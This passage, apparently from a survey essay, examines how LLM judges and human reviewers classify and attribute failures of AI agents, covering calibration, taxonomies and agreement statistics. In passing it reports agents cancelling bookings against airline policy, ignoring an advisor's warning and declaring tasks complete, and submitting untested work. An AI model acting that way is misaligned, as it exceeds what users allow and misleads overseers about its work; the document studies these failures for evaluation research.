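| Hidden-Test Regression | 20 | 11 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 8.2% | 15% |

After correction, hidden-test regressions are about as common as algorithmic bugs, but in the published figures they are less than half as common. The difference matters to developers because an agent that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may need broader testing more than better coding.

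The corrected figures are uncertain. The judge found 10 of the 20 gold cases of hidden-test regression, and with so few cases its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 0.27 to 0.73. The corrected share would be about 28% at the lowest sensitivity in that range and about 10% at the highest. The correction also depends on the gold set being correct, so it can't undo the effects of the union rule or of the missing category for faulty tasks.

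The correction method fails with only two gold cases, because measured sensitivity can then be only 0, 0.5 or 1, and one run can change it by 0.5. For "Wrong Target / Layer", the judge found neither case and raised two false alarms among the other 180 runs. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one is therefore −0.011, and the method would turn an observed share of 2% into −80%. If the judge had found one of the two cases and raised one false alarm, the corrected share would be 2.9%. Neither number is a useful estimate of how often agents edit the wrong place.

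The remedy is to collect more positive cases, but finding them by random sampling takes a long time. If the category occurs in about 1% of failed runs, a team would have to read around 2,700 of them to collect 30 examples. That would take about 900 hours at 20 minutes per run, the time Barke and colleagues' annotators needed. A team can save time by searching for likely cases, but it then has to account for the uneven sampling.

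The denominator in the formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, also determines how much the correction magnifies errors. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this quantity J and reports that the variance of the corrected estimate is proportional to 1/J². All else being equal, an estimate from a judge with a J of 0.36 has four times the variance of one from a judge with a J of 0.72.

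The same paper warns against using one calibration to compare several models. Suppose two agents both have a failure in 10% of their runs. The judge's sensitivity is 0.77 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for the first agent and 0.90 for the second, perhaps because the second writes more confusing logs. The judge would then flag 12.2% of the first agent's runs and 16.7% of the second's. Correcting both with the first agent's figures gives 10% and 16.3%, which widens the false difference.

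Shi and colleagues report that the environment blocked GPT-5.4 in 9.3% of its failures under Terminus-2 and in 3.5% under Codex. They suggest that Terminus-2's protocol suits the model poorly, which may be right. But the gold set had only ten cases of "Environment Block" across all six combinations of model and harness, an average of fewer than two for each. That is far too few to check whether the judge is equally accurate under both harnesses, which limits how much we can conclude from the comparison.

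### A judge that agrees with itself

Running a judge twice costs less than collecting human labels, but it shows only how consistent the judge is, not whether people would agree with it. Trinh and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify more than 3,600 failures on HiL-Bench, a set of coding and database tasks from which people had removed essential information. The agent could pass only by noticing the gaps and asking about them. The judge sorted each failure by the ability involved, such as tool use or logic, and by how the agent had failed. Its kappa between repeated runs was 0.928.

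That self-agreement figure shows that the judge gives stable answers. To check whether the answers were correct, the team reviewed random subsets by hand and refined the definitions until they found no systematic disagreement, but they report no accuracy or kappa against human labels. They did publish such figures for the judge that decides whether an agent's question is relevant, which had 97% precision and 91% recall. Without similar figures for the failure judge, nobody can correct the failure counts, because the formula needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and self-agreement measures neither.

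Im's study shows that a judge can be consistent and still often disagree with a benchmark's scoring. It used tau2-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change records in an airline's or a shop's database. The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the final database and the agent's actions with a reference. Im also had GPT-4.1 mini judge each conversation twice without the reference. Over 2,160 conversations, the judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time and matched the benchmark's verdict 56.2% of the time.

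Almost all the disagreements were conversations that the benchmark failed and the judge passed. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed. Because the benchmark can also be wrong, both were checked against the 120 conversations that people had labelled. After weighting the sample to represent all 2,160 conversations, the benchmark agreed with people on task correctness in 81.8% of conversations and the judge in 58.4%. The judge passed work that people had failed in 39.9% of conversations, and failed work that people had passed in only 1.8%.

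In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change it should have refused, such as cancelling a booking that the airline's policy did not allow the customer to cancel. The judge passed all 11, as these conversations could still end politely with the customer satisfied. Rerunning the judge does not expose this mistake because it makes the same one each time, just as a judge that passed every conversation would agree with itself 100% of the time.

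A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped but made a new kind of error. It passed six of the 11 bad runs when it had no policy document. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that people had judged correct in every respect. A team that changes a judge's model or prompt therefore needs to measure sensitivity and specificity again.

A more consistent judge isn't necessarily a better one. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models each rated the same answers three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical ratings in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, yet LLaMA's ratings tracked human ratings less closely. On mathematics questions, LLaMA's correlation with human ratings was 0.03, compared with 0.51 for Qwen. Both models are much weaker than the current best and rated only single answers, so the sizes of the gaps won't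 carry over to agent runs.

### Different judges, same definitions

Comparing two different models is a harder test because they are less likely to share every mistake. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (Wu, Gao and Yang, 2026) studied agents that answer questions about an image by searching the web. A judge model checked whether each answer was correct and whether the run showed any of six hidden faults, such as citing a page that doesn't support the claim. Two other models, one from the same family as the judge and one from a different family, then repeated these checks on 100 runs.

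| Label | Kappa, same family | Kappa, different family | Raw agreement, different family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 0.916 | 0.817 | 98% |
| Cited source doesn't support the claim | 0.620 | 0.260 | 75% |
| Answer contradicts the image | 0.513 | 0.467 | 79% |
| Invented source | 0.322 | 0.322 | 96% |
| Image not properly used | 0.260 | 0.031 | 25% |

The judges agreed much more on whether an agent was right than on what was wrong with its run. They gave the same answer on invented sources in 96% of cases, so the low kappa there is partly due to the label's rarity. The last row shows a real disagreement, because raw agreement of 25% with a kappa near zero is possible only if one judge applied the label to more than three quarters of the runs and the other to fewer than a quarter.

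Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger models fail in different places instead of failing less. Part of their evidence is that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate agent, had the highest rate of not using the image properly, which is the label the judges agreed on least. They also read some trajectories and found that the model often recognised the image by itself and skipped the image search. The pattern may therefore be real, but its measured size depends on the choice of judge.

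*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen et al., 2026) reports a similar comparison on multi-agent systems. Three judge models received the same final responses, reference answers and failure categories, but their breakdowns of the failures differed noticeably. In one case, a system replied that it could not answer because its tools could not determine which country a politician came from. GPT-OSS-120B classed this as an empty prediction and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a wrong fact. Both labels are defensible because the reply contains text but no answer, and the category definitions evidently did not settle which applies.

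Some of the judge's errors came from missing information. If a system finds the right answer but then gets stuck in a loop of reviews until it runs out of time, a judge that reads only the response and the message history can count the run as a success. Ma and colleagues therefore prefer to assign causes while the system is running, when timeouts and crashes are visible. This gives the judge better evidence, but it still needs a written rule for distinctions such as empty versus wrong answers, and human labels to test whether it follows that rule.

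## Whether one set of categories fits every trajectory

Even a judge that always agrees with human reviewers will give a poor account of an agent's failures if its list of categories doesn't suit the runs. The list can misfit in three ways:

- A failure has no category. The judge has to leave it unlabelled, mark it "other" or force it into a neighbouring category.
- A category cannot occur in the system under study. Its count is zero whatever the agent does, or consists of false alarms.
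- A category is so broad that it covers failures needing different repairs. The count may be correct, but it doesn't tell a developer what to change.

### A failure with no category

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compares five ways of organising copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each arrangement estimated the probability of each of 100 events from a prediction market, where people bet on real outcomes. In one arrangement, the agents revised their estimates until they nearly agreed, for up to three rounds.

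One question was whether the actress Renate Reinsve would receive a Best Actress nomination, which she did. The market probability was 87%, and estimates from four of the arrangements ranged from 83% to 87%. The agents that had to reach agreement started from different positions and settled on 35%.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to place this failure in MAST and concluded that it "does not map cleanly to a single MAST entry". They suggest FM-2.4 as the closest code and describe it as agents reaching different interpretations of the same target, but MAST lists FM-2.4 as information withholding. Neither description fits agents that shared their estimates and then agreed on a bad one.

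One market is enough to show that the gap exists, but not how often it matters. The agreement-seeking arrangement also had the largest average forecasting error of the five, but its differences from the other four were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Counting MAST labels would not reveal this pattern, because MAST has no label for it.

### Categories that depend on how the system is built

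Some of MAST's modes require agents to communicate, so their frequency depends on how much communication a system allows. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, studied a cheap model that carries out a task and can receive advice from a stronger one. They varied how the system decides when to ask. A judge then applied MAST to more than 1,600 failed runs and chose one primary failure mode for each. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the results were:

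| When the system asks for advice | Requests per run | Tasks solved | Failures due to verification | Failures due to ignored input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When its coordinating agent chooses to | 0.41 | 29.3% | 83% | 0% |
| At random moments | 2.53 | 28.0% | 68% | 16% |
| At moments set by fixed rules | 2.75 | 41.3% | 46% | 47% |
| When a trained controller decides | 2.78 | 48.0% | 34% | 58% |

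The system in the first row asked for advice less than once in every two runs, so it had little to ignore, and its 0% doesn't show that it was good at taking advice. A fairer comparison would use the share of received advice that the agent ignored.

Allowing only one primary mode per run creates another difficulty. Sowietzki and colleagues checked 40 runs by hand, including some in which the advisor's last message warned that the work was off track. After each such warning, the agent changed nothing and declared the task complete. Without an advisor, a judge would probably have called the same behaviour a verification failure.

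The totals suggest that some relabelling of this kind took place. Verification failures fell by 44, from 70 with random timing to 26 with the trained controller. But the success rates imply that failures of all kinds fell by only about 30, from 108 to 78 out of 150 runs. Better timing prevented some failures, but part of the fall in verification failures came from runs that still failed under another label. Sowietzki and colleagues warn that such profiles describe the whole system, not the models in it.

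Developers can remove categories that don't apply. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, starts from an earlier taxonomy of multi-agent failures and drops or merges the modes that make no sense for a single agent. Nine modes remain, and none concerns withholding information or ignoring other agents.

*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, November 2026) reused these nine modes to compare an Nvidia model with two fine-tuned versions of it. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled 521 successful and failed runs on 58 tasks. Sandha and colleagues labelled no runs by hand. The Terminal-Bench team had checked its own judge against human annotators, but that check can't establish how accurate the new labels are, because the new judge decided all nine modes in one call and used new conventions and worked examples. When the new judge labelled 20 failed runs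 a second time, it repeated 93% of its decisions, which measures only its consistency.

Some modes were more useful than others in this new setting. Task derailment appeared in one of the 521 runs. Verification faults appeared in about half of the successful runs, so Sandha and colleagues treat them as a habit of the model rather than an explanation of its failures. Step repetition distinguished the models, occurring in 45% of the original model's runs and 37% of the released version's. The worst of the released version's three rounds of testing was better than the original's best.

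Step repetition was informative here partly because its definition covers only repeating something that has already failed. On ITBench, Sebin and colleagues' counts of repetition also included sensible re-checks of a measurement. The same failure mode name can therefore refer to different behaviour in different studies.

### One label, several repairs

The labels for the date-parsing run are all accurate, but none of them records the shortened search output.

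Suppose two more runs also end with an edit to the deprecated copy. In the second run, the search shows both files and the agent picks the wrong one. In the third, the bug report names the deprecated file. All three runs count as "Wrong Target / Layer", but the first needs a better notice from the harness, the second needs an agent that checks which file the application imports, and the third needs a corrected bug report. A developer who sees only the count can't tell which fix is needed.

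Published schemes also group different failures under one category. *COCOABENCH* (2026), a benchmark of 153 tasks, most of which combine at least two of coding, web search and vision, sorts failures into nine categories. One of them, "Tool Result Hallucination", covers both an agent that invents a tool's output and an agent that loses earlier findings because its history has outgrown the context window.

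In the example of the second problem, an agent had to compare drug trials across 47 research papers. The harness dropped the agent's early findings, so it kept fetching the same data until the run ended at turn 71. According to the accompanying explanation, the cause was the lost memory and not a failure of the agent's logic. Saving the agent's notes to a file might help with this run, but training the model not to invent results would not.

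The benchmark's "Infinite Loop" category likewise includes loops caused by broken tools, on the grounds that the agent should have noticed the problem and reported it. That is reasonable for grading an agent, but whoever maintains the tools needs a separate count of the loops that broken tools caused.

### What an almost unused "other" option shows

An "other" option seems like a simple test of coverage, because a judge should use it often if the listed categories often don't fit. The judge in *COCOABENCH*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could write "OTHER" and a short phrase when no listed category fit the failure. It did so in fewer than 0.5% of the runs it classified, which is at most three runs if the percentage refers to the 712 failed runs in the main analysis.

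The list may be complete, at least for this benchmark. The team built the categories by studying trajectories from the same 153 tasks, so few failures should fall outside them.

The other reading is that the judge would have matched almost any failure to a category. The prompt told it to apply a category whenever the failure "partially or primarily" matched the description, to err on the side of inclusion, and to use "OTHER" only when truly nothing fitted. It had to reply with codes alone, without explaining why each category applied.

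The team also shortened the traces the judge read, removing all screenshots and cutting most tool outputs to their first 600 characters or fewer. Yet 29% of the labels were for visual faults, which the judge had to infer from the agent's text and its wrong answer. In the date-parsing run, 600 characters would cover only the first few search matches. If the notice about the cut came after the matches, the judge would never see it and would have no reason to look for a category that mentions it.

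Broad definitions make it even easier to match a failure to a category. "Incorrect Reasoning" covers any failure to construct a valid path to the goal, which could describe much of what goes wrong in a run. A list whose only category was "the agent made a mistake" would hardly ever need an "other" option, but it would be useless for diagnosis.

Two of the benchmark's own examples show how easily one outcome can support different labels. In both, Codex is asked for the month with the highest profit margin on a dashboard and the year with the most volatile margins, and it answers May, with a margin of 26.0%. The "Format Error" example accepts May as correct and faults Codex for leaving out the year. Under "Missing Visual Perception", May is wrong because the dashboard shows March at 15.3%. Each explanation fits its category well, even though they contradict each other about whether May is correct.

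The first reading is plausible for broad types of failure, but the "other" rate is weak evidence for it. How often a judge answers "no match" can depend on the form of the prompt, as Shi and colleagues found when they asked about each category separately. *COCOABENCH* reports no comparison with human labels that could show whether the first reading is correct.

An experiment could separate the two readings. Researchers would collect, say, 100 failed runs in which people agree that a format error was the only fault, delete "Format Error" from the list, and run the judge again. A judge that uses "other" properly should choose it for most of these runs. If the judge moves them to "Incorrect Reasoning" or "Imprecision" instead, its low "other" rate is weak evidence that the list covers the failures.

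To learn what keeps the judge from using "other", the researchers could then repeat the test with complete tool outputs, with neutral instructions, and with a written explanation before each code, changing one condition at a time. To find gaps in the list, they would also need people who have never seen the list to describe a random sample of failures. Other reviewers could then check whether each description fits a category, and whether that category points to a suitable repair.

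### Schemes built for different purposes

Two schemes can divide the same run differently without either being mistaken. Cemri and colleagues built MAST to study why agents that work together fail. Deshpande and colleagues built TRAIL for engineers who debug agents from structured software logs, and they criticise MAST for covering only reasoning and coordination. The two lists are detailed in different places:

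| What happened | MAST | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| A call to an outside service failed | No category | Rate limiting, authentication error, service error, or resource not found |
| The agent invented a fact or a tool's output | No category | Language-only or tool-related hallucination |
| Agents did not share or use information | Information withholding, ignoring another agent's input, or failure to ask for clarification | Task orchestration error is the closest |
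| The agent finished without a proper check | Premature termination, no or incomplete verification, or incorrect verification | No category of its own |
| The agent repeated a step | Step repetition | Resource abuse |

For the date-parsing run, MAST points to the faulty check at step 5, while TRAIL's category for misinterpreted tool output points to the search at step 2. A team using only MAST could reasonably conclude that its agent needs better testing, while a team using only TRAIL could conclude that its agent needs to read search results more carefully.

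The make-up of the sample also affects which categories look important. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions account for 42% of TRAIL's errors. That share may be higher because Deshpande and colleagues tried to provoke errors by adding constraints, such as output limits, to their coding agent's instructions. They rated about 44% of the errors in this group as low impact. Failed calls to outside services were rare, but an agent often cannot recover from one. A team that dropped rare categories to simplify the list could miss some of the most damaging failures.

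TRAIL covers only text, so it has no equivalent of *COCOABENCH*'s visual categories. Many of its categories also have very few examples for testing a judge.

### Extending the list

Defenders of fixed schemes can reply that the categories can change. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "living" taxonomy, Act-ONOMY, which describes agents' behavior in general, not only their failures. It has 10 broad actions, such as planning and evaluating, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 detailed categories.

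Their tool marks passages in a trajectory that indicate a behaviour and labels each one at all three levels. If no sub-action or detailed category fits, it proposes a new one. People can also submit additions to a public repository, where others review them before they enter the taxonomy.

Detailed labels can also combine to describe a failure that nobody listed in advance. In one failed coding run, the tool recorded that the agent concluded its changes had worked, planned to test them, noted that it could not run a server, and submitted anyway. MAST's "no or incomplete verification" would cover this run, but the four labels also show why the agent skipped the test, so one possible fix is to give it a working server. In a larger sample, an agent recognised such a limit and then submitted in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. That difference is too small to show that this pattern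 is linked to failure, and Gao and colleagues say that using the labels for diagnosis needs further validation.

There is better evidence that broad categories carry over to new material. When Gao and colleagues applied their list, Act-ONOMY, to descriptions from seven held-out papers, they found no new actions and only minor variations on existing sub-actions. Cemri and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 on systems that had not been used to build MAST. But the Act-ONOMY test used sentences from research papers, which are much tidier than trajectories.

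The broad categories have succeeded, but it is still unclear whether one list is detailed enough to guide repairs. Gao and colleagues expect the most detailed level to keep growing as new agents appear. This level distinguishes an agent that didn't plan to test from one that couldn't test because it had no server. Some teams avoid the problem by deriving a taxonomy from a single system's traces, but this makes it harder to compare that system with others.

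An extension protocol also depends on which parts of a trajectory are searched. Act-ONOMY's tool searches the agent's thoughts and actions for behaviour, but not the tool outputs the agent receives. In the date-parsing run, the notice about the shortened search appears only in a tool output, so it would not prompt a new category unless the agent commented on it.

A new category can also draw runs away from existing ones, as Shi and colleagues' edits to definitions did. A team that adds "harness cut the search output" halfway through a study would have to relabel the earlier runs and update the gold set before it could tell whether such failures were becoming more common.

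## Whether reviewers agree on why a run failed

A gold set gives each run one correct answer, so the standard pipeline depends on competent reviewers agreeing on that answer. Harbor-Index's two panels chose from a list of categories and reached a kappa of 0.66. Research on failure attribution has a narrower target, the single step where the run went wrong, and the case for one correct answer is weaker there.

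### One agent and one step

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, set the usual format for this research. Each run is labeled with one responsible agent and one decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. A judge's answer counts as correct only if it matches the label.

Judges identify the responsible agent far more often than the responsible step. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent about 60% of the time in the runs from hand-built systems, but the right step only 6.9% of the time. Those runs involve 5.7 agents on average, so a judge can easily pick the right agent for the wrong reason.

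The low step score could mean that judges miss the cause, or that the label is only one of several defensible answers. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, reduced this doubt by producing the failures themselves. They replay a successful run up to a certain step and insert an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep the run only if the error turns the success into a failure. The collection has 12,326 failed runs, each labelled with the agent, the step and the kind of error, and its dataset card lists 17 kinds.

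Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, tested three recent models on both benchmarks: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. When each model read the whole run in a single prompt, the results were:

| Correct answer | Who&When (184 runs) | Inserted errors (300 text runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 62.0–62.5% | 67.4–71.9% (89 multi-agent runs only) |
| Exact step | 14.7–17.9% | 68.3–71.7% |
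| Within one step | 46.2–46.7% | 79.3–83.3% |
| Kind of error | No label | 26.3–28.0% |

We would expect the much higher step score on inserted errors if many of the older labels were debatable. But inserted errors may also stand out from the surrounding text, and the newer benchmark accepts more than one answer for some runs. Miscounting steps may also be part of the problem, since accepting answers that are off by one step nearly triples the single-prompt score on Who&When.

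Ambiguous labels can't explain all the failures on Who&When. Deng and colleagues' own method traces which steps used information from earlier ones, and found the exact step in 49–53% of the same 184 runs. No method could have improved that much if the labels were arbitrary.

The last row of the table matters most for failure taxonomies. Researchers planted an error in each of these runs, but the models correctly named its type in only about a quarter of them. Deng and colleagues' method reached 41% at best. The error types to choose from include hallucination, numerical error and reasoning error, and a wrong figure in a calculation could plausibly fit any of the three.

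Inserted errors can't show how often ordinary failures have a single cause, because the researchers put exactly one error into each run. Measuring this requires several people to read the same ordinary failures.

### Three experts and 289 runs

The best-known attempt to study whether reviewers agree on why a run failed is MP-Bench, a benchmark introduced in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It contains 289 logs of agents working on general assistant tasks. Of these, 169 came from a hand-built system and averaged 33 steps, and 120 came from automatically assembled teams of agents and averaged eight.

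The team hired three freelancers with five, seven and more than ten years of experience in AI. Applicants explained the task in an interview, then labelled trial logs, which the team checked for correctness and clear reasoning. The three experts then went through every log independently. For each step, they recorded whether it was "failure-inducing" and, if so, why and what the agent should have done instead. The work took about 346 hours in total.

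The experts often marked different steps. Of the steps that at least one of them marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Disagreement between two experts reached about 60%.

These percentages leave out the steps that nobody marked, where the experts also agreed. The researchers report no kappa, but the published shares allow a rough estimate:

1. On average, a pair of experts disagreed on (2 × 27.8 + 2 × 56.1) / 3 = 55.9% of the marked steps.
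2. Each expert marked an average of (3 × 16.2 + 2 × 27.8 + 56.1) / 3 = 53.4% of them.
3. Suppose that at least one expert marked 10% of all steps. A pair then disagreed on 5.6% of all steps, and each expert marked 5.3%. Observed agreement is 94.4% and chance agreement is 89.9%, so kappa is about 0.45.
4. If at least one expert marked half of all steps, the same calculation gives about 0.29.

This assumes that the three experts marked steps at similar rates. Either value is well below the 0.66 of Harbor-Index's panels.

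However, the experts' written instructions asked them to mark every agent action as correct or incorrect, including each repetition of the same mistake, rather than to choose a decisive step. Two experts could disagree about several minor slips and still agree on the mistake that ruined the run. One stricter expert would also mark many steps incorrect that the others marked correct. The 60% figure is therefore good evidence that experts disagree about what counts as a mistake, but weaker evidence that they would disagree about which mistake was decisive.

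### Scoring a model against a split panel

MP-Bench keeps the experts' disagreements and uses them to rank steps by consensus rate, the share of experts who marked each step. Steps that all three experts marked rank highest, and a developer should look at those first. Each model analyses a run three times, at a temperature of 1 so that its answers can vary, and the steps are ranked by how often that model marked them.

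The nDCG score compares the two rankings. Each step's credit is its human consensus divided by log₂(position + 1), so a step counts for less further down the list. nDCG is the total credit divided by the total for a perfect ranking.

Suppose three, two and one experts marked steps A, B and C. A model ranks B first, A second and an unmarked step third. In the simplest version of the score, it earns 2 + 3/1.585 = 3.89. A perfect ranking earns 3 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.76, so the model scores 0.82. The scores below count only the top five steps and give extra weight to those with high consensus:

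| System | Hand-built system | Automatically assembled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Best mix of three models | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The models clearly do better than chance. From this, In and colleagues conclude that the poor results on Who&When came from its single-answer format and not from weak models. The experiment doesn't establish that, because their score gives partial credit, unlike exact matching, and they didn't score the same answers both ways.

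Varying a single model's answers also helped very little. For the four larger models in the temperature test, scores at temperatures of 0 and 1 differed by less than 0.02. Mixing different models helped more, as the last row of the table shows. The researchers interpret most of the variation within one model as random, and the differences between models as differences in reasoning. A developer who wants a second opinion would therefore do better to ask a different model.

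GPT-5.1 also graded the models' explanations against the experts' reasons. All but the smallest model averaged between 7.4 and 8.3 out of 10. Two other judge models ranked the explanations similarly, but the researchers don't report a measurement of how well these grades agree with human ones.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Reviewers sometimes disagree about strategy. In the example that opens the MP-Bench paper, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another also accepts starting with code. Both can read the same log carefully and still mark different steps. A written rule about the expected approach would settle this kind of disagreement, but more evidence would not.

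Some disagreements arise because a reviewer has missed something. Deng and colleagues describe a run in which agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieved the tables at step 12, another compared them at step 16, and the answer given at step 19 was five. The correct answer was six, because the second agent had left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in one of the tables. A reviewer who checks that table has good reason to choose step 16, but one who doesn't might blame the search at step 12 or notice only the wrong total at step 19.

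Reviewers may also have different information about the task. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model to read the beginning of a run and decide whether it could still succeed. The model identified 18.2% of the runs that could not when it knew only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the main requirements. For failures in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%. A human reviewer without the full specification could miss the same failures.

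Reviewers can also change their own standards as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this criteria drift. In the study, nine industry practitioners used a tool for building automatic graders of language-model outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out those criteria. Even those who began by grading refined their criteria as they went, and some went back to change earlier grades.

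That study was small and used single outputs, but the same thing could easily happen with long trajectories. A reviewer may accept an agent's quick check in the first few runs, then start counting such checks as failures after seeing several test the wrong file. Two reviewers who read the runs in different orders could therefore label the same run differently, even if they end up with the same standard. To address this, reviewers can revise the codebook during a trial period and then relabel everything they read before the last revision. Fixing the codebook in advance doesn't solve the problem, because reviewers discover some of the criteria only by reading the runs.

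A team could separate these sources of disagreement with a follow-up round in which each reviewer sees the evidence the other cited. If one of them then changes their label, the disagreement probably came from missed evidence. If they accept the same facts and still disagree, they should state what they expected the agent to do and what they mean by a cause. To check for drift, the team could mix some early runs in with later ones and compare the new labels with the originals. MP-Bench's written reasons would be a good starting point, but In and colleagues don't break the disagreements down this way.

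### Three correct answers for one run

Even reviewers who agree on all the facts may mean different things by the step where a run failed. Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench and marked up to three points in each:

- **The decisive error** is the mistake that determined the eventual failure. It isn't necessarily the first mistake in the run.
- **Lock-in** is the point after which the agent never got back on track. A recovery might still have been possible, but none happened.
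- **The first observable sign** is the first visible evidence that something had gone wrong.

Half of the runs had reached their decisive error by step 7 and lock-in by about step 12. The median first sign came at about step 16, and the median run lasted 27 steps.

In one of these runs, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it tried to change to the repository's directory, but the command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, it had settled on building the site in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when Git, the version-control program, reported that the directory was not a repository.

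Reviewers could correctly name step 2 as the original mistake, step 6 as the point after which the agent never recovered, or step 23 as the first point at which a developer could have seen the problem. A benchmark that accepts only one label would mark two of these answers wrong. The choice of step also affects the fix. Checking the current directory at step 2 would have prevented the failure, but an alert on Git errors would have come too late, at step 23.

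The definitions sometimes give the same answer. In 39.1% of the failed runs, the decisive error left the agent no step in which to recover, so the first two points coincide. But in 239 runs, the agent could still have recovered more than ten steps after the decisive error, so reviewers using different definitions would choose points far apart.

Reviewers can also agree on the step but label it differently. In another run, the agent used one command to create a directory and then add a user group. The command returned "sudo: not found", meaning that the program for running commands as an administrator was missing. The agent concluded that it had no permission to create the directory. But the command would have tried to add the group only if the first part had succeeded, so the error was a sign that the directory existed. Zhao and colleagues classify this as a "false premise", meaning that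 the agent acted on an unverified assumption. Another of their categories, "output misreading", covers agents that misinterpret command output or an error message, and it fits at least as well.

False premises account for 30.7% of the decisive errors in the study and output misreadings for 4.4%. Other annotators could agree on what happened in each run but distinguish the two categories differently, which could change both figures considerably.

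### Agreement under a written rule

Defenders of single labels can reasonably reply that MP-Bench's researchers deliberately gave the experts no guidance on how to judge a strategy, which a codebook would supply. MAST's annotators reached an agreement of 0.88 after negotiating their definitions. Agreement can also be high when the question is coarse. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators reached 0.929 on whether the agent or the task was at fault.

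Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a written rule can also work for individual steps. Two annotators labelled each failed run with a fixed codebook. They agreed on the root cause with a kappa of 0.83 and on the three points in time with a kappa of at least 0.94.

Both figures probably overstate how well people would agree on their own. Claude Opus 4.6 first drafted the labels for each run, with supporting evidence, and both annotators worked from that draft. They reviewed the complete trajectory and could change anything, but two people who accept the same plausible suggestion will agree whether or not it is correct. The researchers don't report how often the annotators changed a draft. Having people label some runs without a draft would show how much the drafts affected agreement. The 0.94 is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses such as step 7 against step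 8, so it isn't comparable with the unweighted kappas elsewhere.

The reply is still partly right, because a codebook that specifies the decisive error keeps reviewers from confusing it with lock-in or the first visible sign. But it covers only one question, so the agreement doesn't help a developer who needs the answer to another. Asking for each point separately, as Zhao and colleagues did, preserves more of the information.

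### What a high kappa establishes

If the labellers worked independently and kappa is high, other people with the same training could probably reproduce the counts, and a judge has stable labels to match. A team needs this agreement before comparing categories, because otherwise the totals depend on who did the labelling.

Reviewers can agree on a label and still be wrong about the cause. If two reviewers always chose the first visible sign of trouble, their kappa would be perfect, but in Zhao and colleagues' data that sign typically appears about ten steps after the cause.

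A judge can also match labels without tracing the cause. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always guessing the first step is correct in 15.9% of the 126 Who&When runs from automatically generated systems. The best method in the original study scored 25.4%, but the 95% interval for its advantage over the guess runs from −1 to 19 percentage points. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a simple classifier that uses only the words in each turn matched the labels in 82 of 163 failures, the same number as GPT-4.1. Both matched the label in only 36 failures. Kappa corrects for how often each labeller gives each answer, but not for certain words or a familiar pattern leading both labellers to the same answer.

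Correcting the blamed steps, as Wang and colleagues did, gives better evidence about the cause, but two reviewers can still disagree. In the date-parsing run, one reviewer might blame step 3, where the agent opened the deprecated file, and another might blame step 5, where it ran its own check instead of the project's tests. The run might well have succeeded if either step had been corrected, so the experiment could support both reviewers.

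## How an agentic judge investigates a run

Reviewers sometimes disagree about a failed run because only one of them checked a file or a table. An agentic judge can open the file, repeat a search or run a test before it decides.

### The first agentic judge

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea and the name in *Agent-as-a-Judge*. Their judge checked whether coding agents had met a task's requirements, such as saving images at a certain resolution in a certain folder, but did not explain why the agents failed. Three coding agents each attempted 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Three people also checked the results, then debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

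For OpenHands, one of the three agents, the judge matched the human consensus on 90.4% of requirements without seeing the trajectory and on 90.2% with it. A language model judging in a single call matched it on 60.4% without the trajectory and 70.8% with it. The agentic judge gained nothing from this agent's trajectory. Its advantage came from examining the files the agent had produced. When Zhuge and colleagues added the judge's abilities one at a time, agreement rose from 65.0% to 76.0% with a map of the project, to 82.2% when the judge could also read files, and to 90.4% when it could also locate the files relevant to a requirement.

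They also tried a planning module and a memory of earlier verdicts, but removed both. The plans were unstable, and one wrong verdict in memory could lead to more. Some judges built in 2026 do plan, using much stronger models.

### What the judge receives

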